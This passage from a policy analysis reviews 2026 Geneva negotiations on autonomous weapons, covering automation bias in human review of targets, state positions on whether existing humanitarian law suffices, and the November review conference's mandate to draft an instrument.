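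The most serious gap is that the draft does not apply where a person reviews a machine's recommendations, as staff did before the Minab school strike. The draft tells states to prevent automation bias, provide understandable interfaces and train people in a system's limits, and those measures would do the most good in such reviews. Once a Harpy is in the air, by contrast, there may be no one reviewing its targets, and so no automation bias to prevent.

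Negotiators had reason not to go further, since a rule on all targeting software might cover every database and digital map in a headquarters, and governments that would barely agree on drones would never have agreed to that. But states could have extended the measures on bias, interfaces and training to software that recommends targets, and kept the limits on area and duration for weapons that find and attack targets on their own.

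### Does existing law already do the work?

Russia made this argument most plainly when it told the preparatory meeting in September that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons using AI and that it saw no convincing case for further bans or restrictions. It added that such weapons could reduce the harm done by war. Russia still calls human control an important part of complying with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

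This argument has some merit. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions already prohibit many of the attacks that critics fear, and most of the Geneva prohibitions restate those rules. The argument should appeal to anyone who thinks human control matters only as a means of obeying the law.

States do not agree on what existing law requires. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the detailed rules on verifying targets. It told the group that the word "must" in the report binds each state only to the extent of its own obligations, and that accepting the text did not mean accepting these rules as customary law for all states. Austria, by contrast, warned that many differing national interpretations would undermine the law. Even states with identical treaty obligations could disagree over whether a machine may complete the verification of a target, as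 Sari and the ICRC do.

A new treaty would not automatically fix this. The final report shows how easily negotiators agree on wording that each can interpret differently. A treaty would help only if it settled specific questions, such as whether a weapon may search an inhabited area without a supervisor. The argument from existing law also does not address the concerns of people who care about the moral agency role, because they want a rule that humanitarian law does not yet contain.

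### The review conference of November 2026

The experts had recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. Supporters of a treaty wanted more. The ICRC had asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the September report understated states' progress but was a sufficient basis for starting negotiations. Austria warned that another mandate for discussion would resolve nothing.

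The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. States gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. According to Jurist, a legal news service, they postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is complete. The group will recommend one or the other.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The Stop Killer Robots coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 belong to the convention, they are a large majority of its members, though being open to negotiations is not a commitment to sign. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia repeated that existing law is enough, and its objection to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, Reuters reported. Israel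 also opposed binding rules. China had been more accommodating in September, when it supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk. A diplomat from one of the countries seeking new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems about right. The new mandate is for an instrument itself rather than elements of one, but the states that blocked a treaty mandate in November can use the same consensus rule to block a binding protocol in 2028, and they have given no sign of changing their minds.

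Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to consider a process outside the convention. Governments banned anti-personnel mines that way in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without waiting for the major military powers. Russia says taking autonomous weapons to another forum would be counterproductive. A treaty made elsewhere could include the limits dropped in Geneva, such as the restriction to targets that are military by nature. It would probably not bind the United States, Russia or Israel, at least at first, though they are among the states whose weapons its supporters most want to restrain.
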